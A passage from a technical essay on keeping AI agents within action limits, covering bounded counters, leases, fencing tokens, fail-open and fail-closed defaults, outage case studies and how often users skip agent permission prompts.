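The solution comes from the escrow method, which O'Neil published in 1986 to let more transactions use the same quantity at once in a single database. The method treats the gap between a quantity and its limit as a stock of rights. If a balance is 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights, each permitting a withdrawal of one unit. Three replicas can hold 10 rights each, and as long as none withdraws more than 10, the balance stays at 10 or above without the replicas contacting each other.

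Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, combined escrow with CRDTs to make the bounded counter. Some earlier systems relied on a central server to distribute the rights, but here the replicas pass rights directly to one another. Every replica stores a table, R, and a list, U:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R[*i*][*i*] | Rights created at worker *i* |
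| R[*i*][*j*] | Rights that worker *i* has transferred to worker *j* |
| U[*i*] | Rights that worker *i* has used |

A worker's allowance is the number of rights it created, plus those it received, minus those it gave away or used:

> local rights of *i* = R[*i*][*i*] + Σ R[*j*][*i*] − Σ R[*i*][*j*] − U[*i*]

Both sums run over every other worker *j*. The counter needs three operations to spend and share these rights:

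```text
spend(n):                  # only if local rights of me >= n
    U[me] = U[me] + n

transfer(n, to):           # only if local rights of me >= n
    R[me][to] = R[me][to] + n

merge(other copy):
    for every entry of R and U:
        keep the larger of the two values
```

The counter stays within its limit even when a worker's copy is out of date. Only worker *i* changes row *i* of R and the entry U[*i*], so its own copy always includes every right it has used or given away. The copy may be missing a transfer from another worker, but that only makes the worker's allowance look too small, so it may stop when it still has rights left. Balegas and colleagues also wrote the design in TLA, a formal language for describing systems, and the limit held in every case that their checking tool generated.

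This argument assumes that each worker handles its operations one at a time and never loses its own entries. Parallel calls on worker A still draw on the same allowance, so A needs the conditional update in its own durable database. Restoring an old copy of U would let A reuse rights it had already used.

For refunds, the worker uses up the right when it reserves the unit. If it later cancels the reservation, it can create a replacement right by adding one to R[*i*][*i*].

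### Ten refunds and a partition

A starts with all 10 rights and transfers three each to B and C. The diagonal entries in this table are rights created, and the others are transfers:

| Row | A | B | C | Used | Local rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The session then goes like this:

| Event | A's allowance | B's allowance | C's allowance | Refunds made |
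|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A makes two refunds, B makes three and C makes one | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B needs another unit, and A transfers one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B makes its refund, and all copies merge | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| The network cuts C off; A and C make one refund each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| B gets another request and refuses it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The connection returns, and C transfers a unit to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
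| B makes the last refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

During the partition, the "used" entries are 3, 4, 1 in A's and B's copies but 2, 4, 2 in C's copy. Merging the copies keeps the larger value of each entry and gives 3, 4, 2, which adds up to the correct total of 9 refunds.

A transfer request can get lost or arrive twice, like any other message. When B requests a unit from A, it therefore includes the number of rights it has already received from A, here 3. After A makes the transfer, its own record shows 4. If a second copy of the request arrives, it still contains the 3, so A ignores it.

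### What the tests showed

Balegas and colleagues built the counter on top of Riak and ran it in three Amazon data centres, in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. Round trips between data centres took roughly 80 to 160 milliseconds. They compared the counter with Riak's weakly consistent counters, which each site updated on its own, and with a strongly consistent setup, in which one data centre handled every update.

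| Test | Weak consistency | Strong consistency | Bounded counter, server version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients spend from a budget of 6,000 | Overspent, and by more with more clients | Never overspent | Never overspent |
| Delay under light load | Low at every site | Low near the main data centre, high elsewhere | About 2 milliseconds more than weak consistency |
| Many clients update one counter | Throughput held up under load | 50% of operations failed with 100 clients, 90% with 200 | Slightly higher throughput than weak consistency |

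The failures under strong consistency came from Riak's conditional write, which fails if another client has changed the value first. A database that makes the second update wait would have slower calls instead of failed ones. The bounded counter's high throughput depended heavily on its server combining many updates into one write. Without that feature, its throughput was much lower than under weak consistency. A simpler version, which ran in the clients' software, also slowed down when many clients used one counter.

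In another test, five clients used up a budget of 6,000. Most operations were fast, but a few were delayed while a replica fetched more rights, and these delays became more frequent as the budget ran out. Once the budget was gone, replicas refused operations quickly, because their own copies showed that no replica had rights left to share. A limit of 10 refunds is close to running out from the start, so a larger share of its refunds would have to wait for a transfer.

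### Idle allowances

B refused a customer during the partition while C had a unit to spare, because the limit had been divided in advance. If every customer had contacted B and no units could move, the session would have stopped after three refunds with seven unused. More workers make the problem worse. If 20 workers share 10 refunds, at least half of them have no allowance. Under Khan's equal split, all three subagents were similarly refused because each share was too small.

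Zhu and Wang point out another problem with equal shares. If an agent can create workers while it runs, the designer has to set aside shares for the most workers it might create.

Allowances can instead follow demand, or move when a worker asks:

| Division | How it works | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Each worker gets the same share at the start | Needs no messages afterwards | A busy worker refuses while others hold spare units |
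| By demand | Workers that run low collect units in the background | Most actions find a unit ready | Units may be in the wrong place when the network fails |
| On request | A worker asks for a unit when it lacks one for an action | Can use the last spare unit | The customer waits, and the request fails if no holder is reachable |

Balegas and colleagues combine the last two. In the background, a worker whose allowance falls below a threshold requests half the difference between their allowances from a worker with more. If one has 100 units and the other has 20, the second requests 40 and both end up with 60. The donor never gives away more than half its allowance. When the units are whole refunds, this rule can't move the last one, because half the difference between 1 and 0 is half a refund. The worker with none then has to request it directly when a customer needs it.

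In Antidote, a database that includes the bounded counter, the developer chooses each replica's initial share. Shapiro and colleagues describe how a pharmacy with spare budget could give some to another pharmacy before that one runs short. A shop that expects most refunds in one region could give that region a larger share at the start and still move units later.

Workers can also draw units in batches from a central ledger. If the ledger can handle only 10 updates per second, giving out 100 units per update would support up to 1,000 actions per second. But a worker that crashes may leave up to 100 units idle, so batches suit a large token budget much better than a limit of 10 refunds. For the support agent, a single shared database wastes fewer units than dividing the limit among workers in any way.

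### A bounded counter for faulty machines

The bounded counter relies on each replica to stay within its own allowance, so one malicious replica could approve unlimited actions. *Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) addresses this problem on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers, called validators, maintain together. A similar design could help several companies share a limit when they don't trust each other's machines.

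The system has 3*f* + 1 validators, up to *f* of which may behave in any way at all. Each payment needs signatures from 2*f* + 1 of them. No validator has an allowance of its own to spend. Instead, each honest validator limits the total amount of the payments it signs:

> signing budget = balance × (*f* + 1) / (2*f* + 1)

With *f* = 1, there are four validators and each payment needs three signatures. If the account holds 9 units, each validator may sign payments for two-thirds of that, or 6 units. If one validator is malicious and signs everything, each payment still needs signatures from at least two of the three honest validators. For payments of one unit each, those three can provide 3 × 6 = 18 signatures, so at most nine payments can go through, which equals the balance.

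The malicious validator could also refuse to sign anything. Each payment then needs all three honest validators, whose budgets run out after six payments even though the account still holds 3 units. To continue, the account's owner sends an update listing the completed payments, and the validators calculate new budgets of 2 from the remaining balance. After two more payments, the owner can spend the last unit in an ordinary transaction. With many validators, the signing budget approaches half the balance, so about half the balance can't be spent until the next update.

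None of these steps needs consensus. Sridhar and colleagues use it elsewhere in Stingray, to resolve conflicts between transactions that can't run together. When many payments came from one account, Stingray processed 20,000 transactions per second. The system it builds on processed 2, because it handles payments from the same account one after another. On transactions that could already run in parallel, the two systems performed about equally.

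The guarantee applies to payments that take effect only with enough signatures. To protect refunds made through an ordinary payment company, something would have to check the signatures before each refund goes out.

### Allowances that expire

If a worker disappears, its unused allowance is lost unless other workers can recover it. Balegas and colleagues note that the other replicas can recover the rights of a site that has failed for good, because every replica records who holds them. But those records may be out of date. During the partition above, A's and B's copies showed that C had two units left, when it had only one. If C had failed then and B had taken over both units, the session would have reached 11 refunds. If C had still been running, it could have spent its remaining unit too, for a total of 12.

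A designer might give each allowance a time limit, so that a worker loses the right to use it even when nobody can contact that worker. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, introduced this idea for computers that keep copies of files from a server. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited period. For an allowance, it could work as follows:

1. Grant. The ledger gives C three units for 60 seconds.
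2. Renewal. C asks for more time before the lease ends.
3. Expiry. If C hasn't renewed the lease, it must stop using the units.

In Gray and Cheriton's original system, a computer with a lease on a file could read its own copy without contacting the server. Before the server changed the file, it had to get each leaseholder's approval or wait for the lease to expire. A crashed leaseholder could therefore delay a change only until its lease expired.

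Short leases return units sooner after a crash, but they need more renewals. Gray and Cheriton measured the added traffic using a record of file use from one computer. With 10-second leases, keeping copies consistent took 10% of the traffic needed to check at every use, and the server's total traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Refund allowances are used differently from files, so a shop would need its own measurements to choose a lease length.

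The worker can't use the whole period, because the lease takes time to reach it and the clocks may disagree:

> usable time = time granted − message delay − allowance for clock error

With a 60-second lease, 0.2 seconds of delay and a 1-second clock allowance, C should stop after 58.8 seconds. If the delay and clock allowance together exceed the lease, C has no usable time.

Clock errors can cause either overshoot or idle units:

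| Clock error | Effect on the allowance |
|---|---|
| The ledger's clock runs fast | The ledger may give the units away while C still uses them |
| C's clock runs slow | C may keep using the units after the ledger has given them away |
| The ledger's clock runs slow | The units stay idle longer than necessary |
| C's clock runs fast | C stops early |

If C's clock runs 10% slow, for example, C measures 60 seconds when almost 67 have passed. A clock allowance of 1 second wouldn't cover the difference. The designer has to know how much the speeds of the two clocks can differ, but the clocks don't need to show the same time of day, because the ledger can send the lease as a duration.

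A server that restarts after a crash must also respect the leases it granted earlier. The simplest method is to save the length of the longest one and wait that long after restarting. Otherwise, the server must save a record of each lease.

### A request can outlast its lease

Even with perfect clocks, a refund request that C has already sent can take effect after C's lease expires. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes two ways this can happen. A program may pause for longer than the lease, for example to free unused memory, which has sometimes taken several minutes. The network may also delay a message. In one incident at the code-hosting site GitHub, some messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

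Suppose the session has made 9 refunds and C holds the last unit:

| Time | Event | Refunds made |
|---|---|---|
| 58 seconds | C checks its lease, which is still valid, then pauses | 9 |
| 60 seconds | The lease expires, and the ledger gives the unit to B | 9 |
| 65 seconds | B makes a refund | 10 |
| 90 seconds | C resumes and sends its refund request | 11 |

Another check just before sending wouldn't solve this, because C could pause between that check and the request.

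Kleppmann's solution is a fencing number, which rises each time the right passes to a new holder. C's lease has number 33 and B's has 34. Each worker includes its number in every request. When C's late request arrives with number 33, the receiver has already processed one with number 34, so it rejects C's request.

With a refund allowance, the same unit can still be used for two refunds if C's request, numbered 33, arrives before B's first request, numbered 34. The receiver has no record of 34 yet, so it accepts C's request and then B's. To prevent this, the receiver must record the new number before B gets the unit. Zhu and Wang require every gateway (a program that all protected requests must pass through) to do so before the ledger reissues an allowance.

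A payment company has no record of the shop's fencing numbers, so the shop has to check them at its own gateway, the limiter process that holds the payment credentials. Checking the number only at the ledger isn't enough if C can still contact the payment company directly. The gateway also has to keep a separate number for each allowance, because with one shared number, a new lease for B could block A's valid requests.

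A fencing number can't cancel a request that the gateway has already accepted. If C's refund passed the gateway just before number 34 took effect, the payment company may still carry it out later, so the refund's unit stays in the count.

### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann made this argument in a critique of Redlock, a method for locking with Redis. A program asks five independent Redis machines for the lock and gets it if a majority agree. The lock expires after a set time, so it is also a lease. A designer might use it to let only one worker at a time make refunds.

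Kleppmann had two main objections. First, Redlock gives each holder a random value but no rising number, so a receiver can't tell which holder is newer. Second, it depends on timing to be safe, as this example shows:

1. Program 1 gets the lock from machines A, B and C.
2. The clock on C jumps forward, so C's part of the lock expires early.
3. Program 2 gets the lock from C, D and E.
4. Both programs have a majority, so both go ahead.

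Kleppmann wrote that one Redis machine is enough for a lock that only prevents duplicate work, because an occasional failure does little harm. If a failure would corrupt data or cause other serious damage, he recommended using a consensus system and fencing numbers.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and designed Redlock, argued in a reply on his blog, antirez (2016), that people need strong locks most when the receiver has no other way to prevent conflicting actions. If a receiver can already reject an old lock holder, it may not need such a lock. He added that a program can also protect data by writing a random value when it starts work and making its final change only if that value is still there.

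Antirez replied that the machines' clocks need only run at similar speeds, and that administrators can prevent sudden jumps. Redlock also checks the time again after contacting the machines, and the program discards the lock if it has already expired because of a pause or network delay. This check answers Kleppmann's example of a program that pauses while waiting for the lock. But antirez accepted that a program can still pause after the final check, and said that every lock with an expiry time has this problem. He also agreed that Redis should use a clock that can't jump when someone resets the time.

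Kleppmann added a note the next day that the reply made some good points but hadn't changed his conclusions. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide on Sanfilippo's website, says Kleppmann and Sanfilippo agree that fencing numbers give stronger guarantees when the receiver supports them. It recommends consensus or fencing when a failed lock would be catastrophic.

They still disagree about whether Redlock's timing assumptions are reasonable, but the shop doesn't need to settle that question, because in both accounts a worker can pause after its last check and send a refund too late. The random value doesn't help with an ordinary payment company, because the company would have to check it before paying. With a shared database, the shop doesn't need a separate lock, because the conditional update already controls who gets each unit.

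### When another worker may use the allowance

An expired lease is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that C's units are unused. An expiry that frees units automatically can cause the same overshoot as a timeout that does. Zhu and Wang allow the ledger to reissue an allowance only after these steps:

1. The ledger closes C's allowance to new reservations and assigns a higher fencing number.
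2. Every gateway that protects the allowance records the new number and rejects new requests with the old one.
3. The system settles every transfer that C had started, so that either the recipient has accepted the units or C's allowance has them back.
4. Every refund that C had started ends as spent, cancelled or forfeited.
5. One transaction moves the units that are provably unused to the new holder and records the decision, so that a repeated message can't move them twice.

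If a gateway is on C's side of a partition, the ledger can't confirm the second step, so C's units have to stay with C until the connection returns, even if the lease has expired. The shop also needs C's own records, or equally reliable evidence, to show which units C didn't use or transfer.

Suppose C had three units when its lease expired. It had paid one refund, sent a second request without getting a reply, and left the third unit unused. B can't have the third unit yet, because the outcome of the second refund is unknown. If the payment service confirms that refund, or an administrator forfeits its unit, the ledger can give B the one unused unit. If the service confirms that the refund can never go through, the ledger can give B two units.

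## Decide what happens when the limit cannot be checked

A worker that holds an allowance can keep working through a network failure until the allowance runs out. The support agent normally relies on one shared database, so if that database stops responding, the harness can't reserve a unit for the next refund. The designer should decide in advance what the harness does then, because otherwise the outcome depends on the error handling. The refund stops if nothing catches the database error, but it goes out uncounted if a general error handler logs the problem and continues.

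The harness has four choices. It can refuse every refund (fail closed), allow every refund (fail open), pause and retry, or continue on a small allowance that the ledger deducted from the limit before the outage. Suppose the session has paid 6 refunds when the database goes down for 40 minutes, and the agent can make two refunds per minute:

| Choice | Refunds during the outage | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
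| Refuse | None | None |
| Allow | Up to 80 | Up to 76 |
| Pause and retry | None, then up to four | None |
| Continue on an allowance of two | Up to two | None |

Refusing makes sense when one action too many does more harm than one too few, and when someone else can do the work in the meantime. Kubernetes (2022), the project behind widely used software for running programs across many machines, notes that refusing when a check is unavailable, called failing closed, also stops attackers from bypassing the check by disabling it. The drawback is that refusing blocks actions that are within the limit, in this case four more refunds.

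Allowing the action makes sense when the limit only prevents minor waste. If the shop caps order look-ups at 500 per session to keep its website fast, it shouldn't stop answering customers just because the limiter is broken.

Pausing suits work that can wait. The harness saves the request and carries it out once the ledger responds, and the customer may never notice the delay. Retrying only postpones the decision, so the harness needs a deadline after which it refuses or asks a person. Until then, the agent should tell the customer that the shop has received the request but should not promise a refund, because other refunds may use up the limit first.

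The allowance keeps some refunds going without exceeding the limit, but it has to be in place before the outage begins.

### How often a check fails

If each check succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a run needs *n* checks, then:

> share of runs interrupted = 1 − *p*ⁿ

A success rate of 99.9% sounds high, but a run of 200 actions has only a 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, chance of passing every check. About 18% of runs are interrupted:

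| Checks per run | Each succeeds 99.9% of the time | Each succeeds 99.99% of the time | 99.9%, with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

The row for 20 checks fits a support session that uses its whole limit of 10 refunds, because each refund needs its first two ledger updates to succeed before the request can be sent. The third update, which settles the refund, can fail without stopping anything because the unit stays reserved.

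The last column is correct only if a check that has just failed has the usual 99.9% chance of succeeding a moment later. That is true when a message was dropped but not when the database is down, so retries are not a complete solution.

Suppose the ledger fails only once a month, for 43 minutes, which also makes it available 99.9% of the time. A 20-minute run is interrupted if any part of it overlaps the outage, and the chance of that is (43 + 20) minutes out of the 43,200 in a month, or about 0.15%. This is far below 18%, but retrying for a few seconds saves almost none of these runs. The interruptions also come close together. A shop with 500 such runs a day would have about 22 interrupted within roughly an hour, and its staff would have to deal with all of those customers at once.

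### Why outages cluster

Copies of a service often fail together because they share code, data, equipment or storage. According to Google's outage report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full, this happened on 12 June 2025 to Service Control, a service much like a limiter. Service Control runs separately in every region and checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within policy and quota.

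On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control, but the code lacked proper error handling. Google released the code region by region, but no policy used it yet, so the gradual release didn't expose the fault. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and copies of it reached every region within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly around the world, and customers' requests failed.

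Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions, where restarting copies of Service Control overloaded their shared database by all reading from it at once. They didn't wait for random intervals before trying again. Google published its first notice about an hour late because the outage had taken down its status page.

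Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, had an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes on the same day. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) traces it to a storage system that many of the company's products shared. Part of that system ran on another company's cloud, which had failed. According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), the company had knowingly accepted this risk when it moved to a single storage provider earlier that year.

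Backup equipment can share a fault too. Google Cloud (2026) describes an outage of just over six hours in its London region in October 2026, which began when a power cable failed. Neither the main controller nor its standby started the generators, because both ran the same faulty logic and read the same sensors. Work then moved to neighbouring zones (separate groups of data centres in the region) and overloaded them. Some databases with a standby copy took up to 95 minutes to begin switching to it. A ledger spread over three zones could therefore have trouble even if only one zone loses power.

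When failures come in clusters, agents should space out their retries. AWS recommends exponential backoff with full jitter, in which each caller waits a random time up to a maximum that grows with every attempt. If 1,000 paused agents all retried every second, they could overload the ledger just as it recovered. When retries run out, AWS advises using a fallback or human review. The shared retry counter that AWS recommends should be in a different database from the ledger, or both will fail at the same time.

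### How far failing open can overshoot

After the June outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. This is reasonable for quotas, because most of the refused requests were probably within their quotas and Google can charge customers for extra use afterwards. Google didn't specify which checks would fail open. Failing open would be much harder to justify for authorisation, where it could let strangers into customers' systems.

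A refund limit has no bill to correct the excess later, so the designer should calculate how large the excess could be:

> overshoot ≤ workers × actions per minute per worker × minutes without checks

In the example above, one worker making two refunds per minute for 40 minutes makes 80 refunds. The first four use up the rest of the limit, so the overshoot is 76. If nobody adds the 80 refunds to the ledger afterwards, it still shows 6 and allows four more, which raises the overshoot to 80. Three workers could make 240 refunds in 40 minutes, and 960 in the 2 hours and 40 minutes that Google's slowest recovery took. Genuine customers are unlikely to request refunds that fast, but a faulty or manipulated agent might issue them that fast.

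The harness can cap the first two factors, but nobody knows in advance how long an outage will last. A designer who wants to fail open can therefore limit how long the workers do so. If three workers fail open for five minutes and then refuse further refunds, they make at most 30 uncounted refunds.

A bank wants every balance to stay at zero or above, and only withdrawals can break that rule. A cash machine that loses contact with the bank can therefore keep accepting deposits, but it limits withdrawals to a fixed amount, such as $200. It can't check the balance, so a customer with $50 may take out $200 and end up $150 overdrawn. The bank accepts this because it earns more when machines keep working, and it can charge the customer a fee and expect repayment. A shop would find it harder to recover a refund.

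The cash machine's cap limits the overshoot but doesn't prevent it, because the bank hasn't set the $200 aside from the customer's balance. If three machines lost contact and each kept its own count, the same customer could withdraw $600.

Deducting the allowance in advance removes the overshoot. The ledger treats the allowance as another group of units in use:

> spent + reserved + unknown + set aside ≤ 10

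If the ledger sets aside two units, it gives out at most eight others, and the harness can pay at most two refunds on its own, however long the outage lasts. In normal operation, a session with one worker can still make all ten refunds, because the agent can use the two reserved units for the ninth and tenth. With several workers, some units may go unused, as they did with bounded counters.

A harness that works without the ledger also lacks the claim records and idempotency keys stored there, so it needs its own durable store for the allowance, the claims it pays and their keys. During an outage it should pay only newly opened claims that no other worker handles, because an older claim may already have a refund in progress under a key that the harness can't look up. If it has already tried to reserve a unit for a claim, it should send the refund with the key from that attempt, because the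 ledger may have saved the reservation. A harness that fails open needs the same precautions.

### What existing software does by default

Envoy, a program that forwards network requests between services, can check each request with a separate rate-limit service before forwarding it. If that service doesn't respond, a setting called "failure_mode_deny" determines whether Envoy refuses the request. A comment in an older version of the code, published on pkg.go.dev, gives the default as false, so Envoy forwards the request unless the developer changes the setting.

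Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)* also describes a setting that refuses only a percentage of requests during an outage, such as 50%. This protects an overloaded service while letting some traffic through. For refunds, a 50% setting would halve the expected overshoot, but the overshoot would still grow with the length of the outage.

Envoy waits 20 milliseconds for the rate-limit service by default. A limiter that takes 100 milliseconds because it keeps its ledger in distant regions would miss that deadline every time. By default, Envoy would let every request through, even though no machine had failed. Envoy's *Rate limit* describes a counter that an auditor can use to detect this. The counter records the requests that Envoy allowed because the check returned an error.

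If the developer chooses to refuse requests when the check fails, Envoy returns 500 for them by default, and 429 for requests over the limit. The harness should distinguish the two, because only the failed check is worth retrying.

In Kubernetes, an admission webhook is an outside check that the system consults before changing anything in a cluster, the group of machines it manages. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* says these checks fail closed by default and warns that an outage may block compliant changes. For webhooks that edit requests, such as by adding a missing setting, it recommends failing open and having another check inspect the final version. If the webhook is down, requests that already comply can go through, and the later check can stop the rest before they take effect.

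Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes, has the opposite default. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, it lets changes through when its webhook is down and relies on a later audit to find any that break the rules. This works for a setting that an administrator can correct, but an audit would catch an improper refund only after the customer had been paid.

Phone companies need a rule for prepaid customers when the server that holds their balances stops responding. Bertz (2019), in *Diameter Credit-Control Application*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8506, defines three options for a service in progress:

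- **Terminate**, the default, ends the service if the server doesn't answer in time.
- **Retry and terminate** tries another server if one is available, and ends the service if that fails too.
- **Continue** also tries another server, but provides the service even if none responds.

The names don't fully describe what the settings do. Under "retry and terminate", the equipment starts providing the service when a short timer runs out, then keeps waiting for an answer until the request times out. The recommended timer is about 10 seconds and the standard's example of a request timeout is 120 seconds, so a customer could get almost two minutes of unapproved service. A designer should check what a setting does during the wait as well as at the end.

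For one-off purchases, the equipment by default refuses service only if it can establish that the customer wasn't charged. Otherwise it provides the service, stores the charge and sends it later, marked as a possible duplicate. Bertz notes that the account may be empty by then, so the company might not be paid.

For refunds, by contrast, the equipment should always store the request after a temporary failure and resend it later. A refund adds credit to the customer's account on the same server, so it can't take effect until the server receives it. The customer gets the money late, which is the same result as pausing.

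The balance server can send the failure setting with its answers, which overrides the equipment's own setting. A limiter could do the same by attaching a rule to each allowance, so that the harness already has the rule when contact fails. But a refund ledger shouldn't copy how the standard handles a failure during a session. When the balance server detects one, it returns the reserved units to the customer's account, and in a refund ledger this would free units whose payments might still go through.

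| System | Default when the check is unavailable | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy, rate limits | Allow | Refuse all requests, or a percentage |
| Kubernetes, admission webhooks | Refuse | Allow |
| Gatekeeper | Allow and audit later | Refuse |
| Bertz, service in progress | End the service | Try another server, then end or continue |
| Bertz, one-off purchase | Provide it if the charge is uncertain, and send the charge again later | Provide it and drop the charge |

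### Sort actions by reversibility and urgency

These defaults differ because mistakes and delays have different costs in each system. A designer can sort an agent's actions in the same way, by asking how easily someone could undo the action and what would happen if it waited an hour:

| | Can wait | Can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Pause and retry, such as when updating a customer's contact details | Allow, record and check afterwards, such as when holding a parcel that is about to leave the warehouse |
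| **Hard to undo** | Pause, then pass to a person, such as when making a refund | Use an allowance set aside in advance, then ask a person, such as when moving the shop to a spare database during a failure |

Actions that fail open still need a cap that works without the ledger, such as a maximum rate in the harness. One held parcel is easy to release, but if an agent holds 5,000 parcels during an outage, the problem may take days to fix.

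One agent can follow several of these rules. Kubernetes suggests something similar for webhooks, with critical checks failing closed and less critical ones failing open. Cloudflare did both during the June outage. According to Hartman and Desai, its login service, Access, failed closed, so every login that depended on a user's identity failed. For Turnstile, which tests whether a website's visitors are human, engineers switched off some calls to the failed storage so that visitors could get through. While those calls were off, a token meant for one use could work several times, which is the kind of error a refund limit has to prevent.

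Since then, Cloudflare has reviewed how its important products fail. Where possible, they now continue with the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, Cloudflare chooses between failing open and failing closed by judging whether reduced service is better than none. For example, if its bot detection system receives data it can't read, the system uses the old configuration. If that is unavailable, Cloudflare lets the traffic through.

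A limiter can safely use old copies of some data, but not all. If the service that stores the shop's settings is down, the harness can continue with a saved limit of 10, as long as nobody has lowered it. An old copy of the count is dangerous because it leaves out the latest refunds.

### When refusing is dangerous

Stopping an agent can cause damage if it has already started something. Suppose an agent that may make at most 20 changes to live systems is moving the shop to a replacement database:

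1. It stops the old database from accepting new orders.
2. It copies the latest orders to the new database.
3. It connects the website to the new database.
4. It lets the new database accept orders.

If the limiter becomes unreachable after the first step and the harness fails closed, the shop can't take orders until someone intervenes. Failing open would let the repair continue, but would also remove the limit from an agent with access to live systems.

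The agent can avoid both problems by reserving units for the whole repair in advance. It needs four units for the steps and one more for reopening the old database if the repair fails, so it starts only if the limiter reserves all five. The program that carries out the changes saves permission for only those five changes locally, so it doesn't need to check with the limiter again. Afterwards, the limiter releases any unit that the agent provably didn't use. The drawback is that five of the 20 units are unavailable for other work during the repair.

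The designer has to do this planning. Zhu and Wang use "fault tolerance" to mean that the limit holds through failures, but a limit that holds doesn't ensure that the agent stops at a safe point.

The support agent can cause a smaller version of the same problem. If it cancels an order and then can't reserve the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money, so it should reserve the refund first.

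Sometimes the limiter is down because of the fault that the agent has to repair. Gatekeeper's guide gives the example of someone deleting every machine in a cluster, including those that run Gatekeeper. If Gatekeeper's webhook fails closed, the cluster can't add a machine until the webhook approves it, and the webhook can't run until the cluster has a machine. Administrators can break this deadlock by deleting the webhook's configuration, because Kubernetes doesn't send that change to webhooks for approval.

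An emergency route therefore mustn't depend on the system that has failed. Cloudflare had an emergency override for disconnecting its WARP software, which links users' devices to its network, but the override was unavailable during the June outage because it relied on the storage that had failed. The repair agent's emergency route should have its own credentials, log and small limit.

A check can also delay recovery without blocking it. When a data centre zone fails, Kubernetes marks the programs there as unavailable so that traffic can go elsewhere. Each of these updates may trigger a webhook, and if the webhook is overloaded, traffic keeps going to the failed zone for longer. Kubernetes recommends exempting such automatic responses from webhooks.

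### The refund agent's decision table

The support agent's refunds are hard to undo but can usually wait, and its specification allows false stops, so the harness pauses and then passes customers to staff. The shop also sets aside two of the 10 units for urgent refunds when no staff are on duty. The times in the table are examples, except for the 24 hours, which comes from Stripe's rule for idempotency keys.

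| Situation | What the harness does | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger responds that 10 refunds have been paid | Refuses without retrying and passes the customer to staff | None |
| The ledger doesn't respond | Retries the same claim for 30 seconds, with random delays that grow longer | One unit at most, because each claim has one record |
| There is still no response, and the refund can wait | Saves the request, tells the customer that the shop has received it, and passes it to staff after an hour | None, unless an earlier attempt reserved a unit |
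| There is still no response, the refund is urgent and no staff are on duty | Pays a newly opened claim from the allowance; if the allowance is empty or the claim is older, saves the request for staff | Uses a unit that the ledger has already deducted |
| The ledger fails after reserving a unit but before recording the time of sending | Doesn't send the refund, and waits for the ledger | The unit stays reserved |
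| The harness has sent the refund, but the payment service doesn't reply | Sends it again with the same key, up to 24 hours after the first attempt | The unit stays in the count |
| The payment service replies, but the ledger is unreachable | Saves the reply on its own disk and settles the refund later | The unit stays reserved |
| The agent wants to look up an order or answer a question | Continues as normal | None |
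| Staff pay a saved request by hand | Deletes the request, so that the customer isn't paid again | None, because the limit doesn't cover refunds by staff |
| The ledger responds again | Reports refunds paid from the allowance, then retries saved requests after random delays | Allowance units that the harness used move to spent |

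## Keep the limit from being switched off

The harness can follow every row of that table and still overpay if a manager, tired of refusals, has raised the limit from 10 to 10,000. Safety engineers often warn that people disable protections that get in the way of their work. If the same is true of limits on agents, a false stop delays a refund and also makes someone more likely to switch the limit off.

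### What users of agents do

No published study appears to measure how often operators switch off an action limit, raise it or set it to refill automatically. The nearest figures are about permission prompts, where an agent asks a person before it acts. Running an agent without prompts is more like switching off a limit than approving a prompt is, because it removes the check in advance. A person who approves a prompt leaves the check in place, and may have read the request and agreed with it.

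Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Some of the sessions that skipped prompts may have run in an isolated environment, where skipping them does little harm. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

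Experienced users skip prompts more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises another Anthropic study, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product as possible causes, so irritation may not be the reason.

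Some smaller studies do suggest that people bypass approval prompts out of irritation. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. A third said they had become less careful over time and 21% approved requests by default, but 22% refused blanket permission and wanted to be asked each time.

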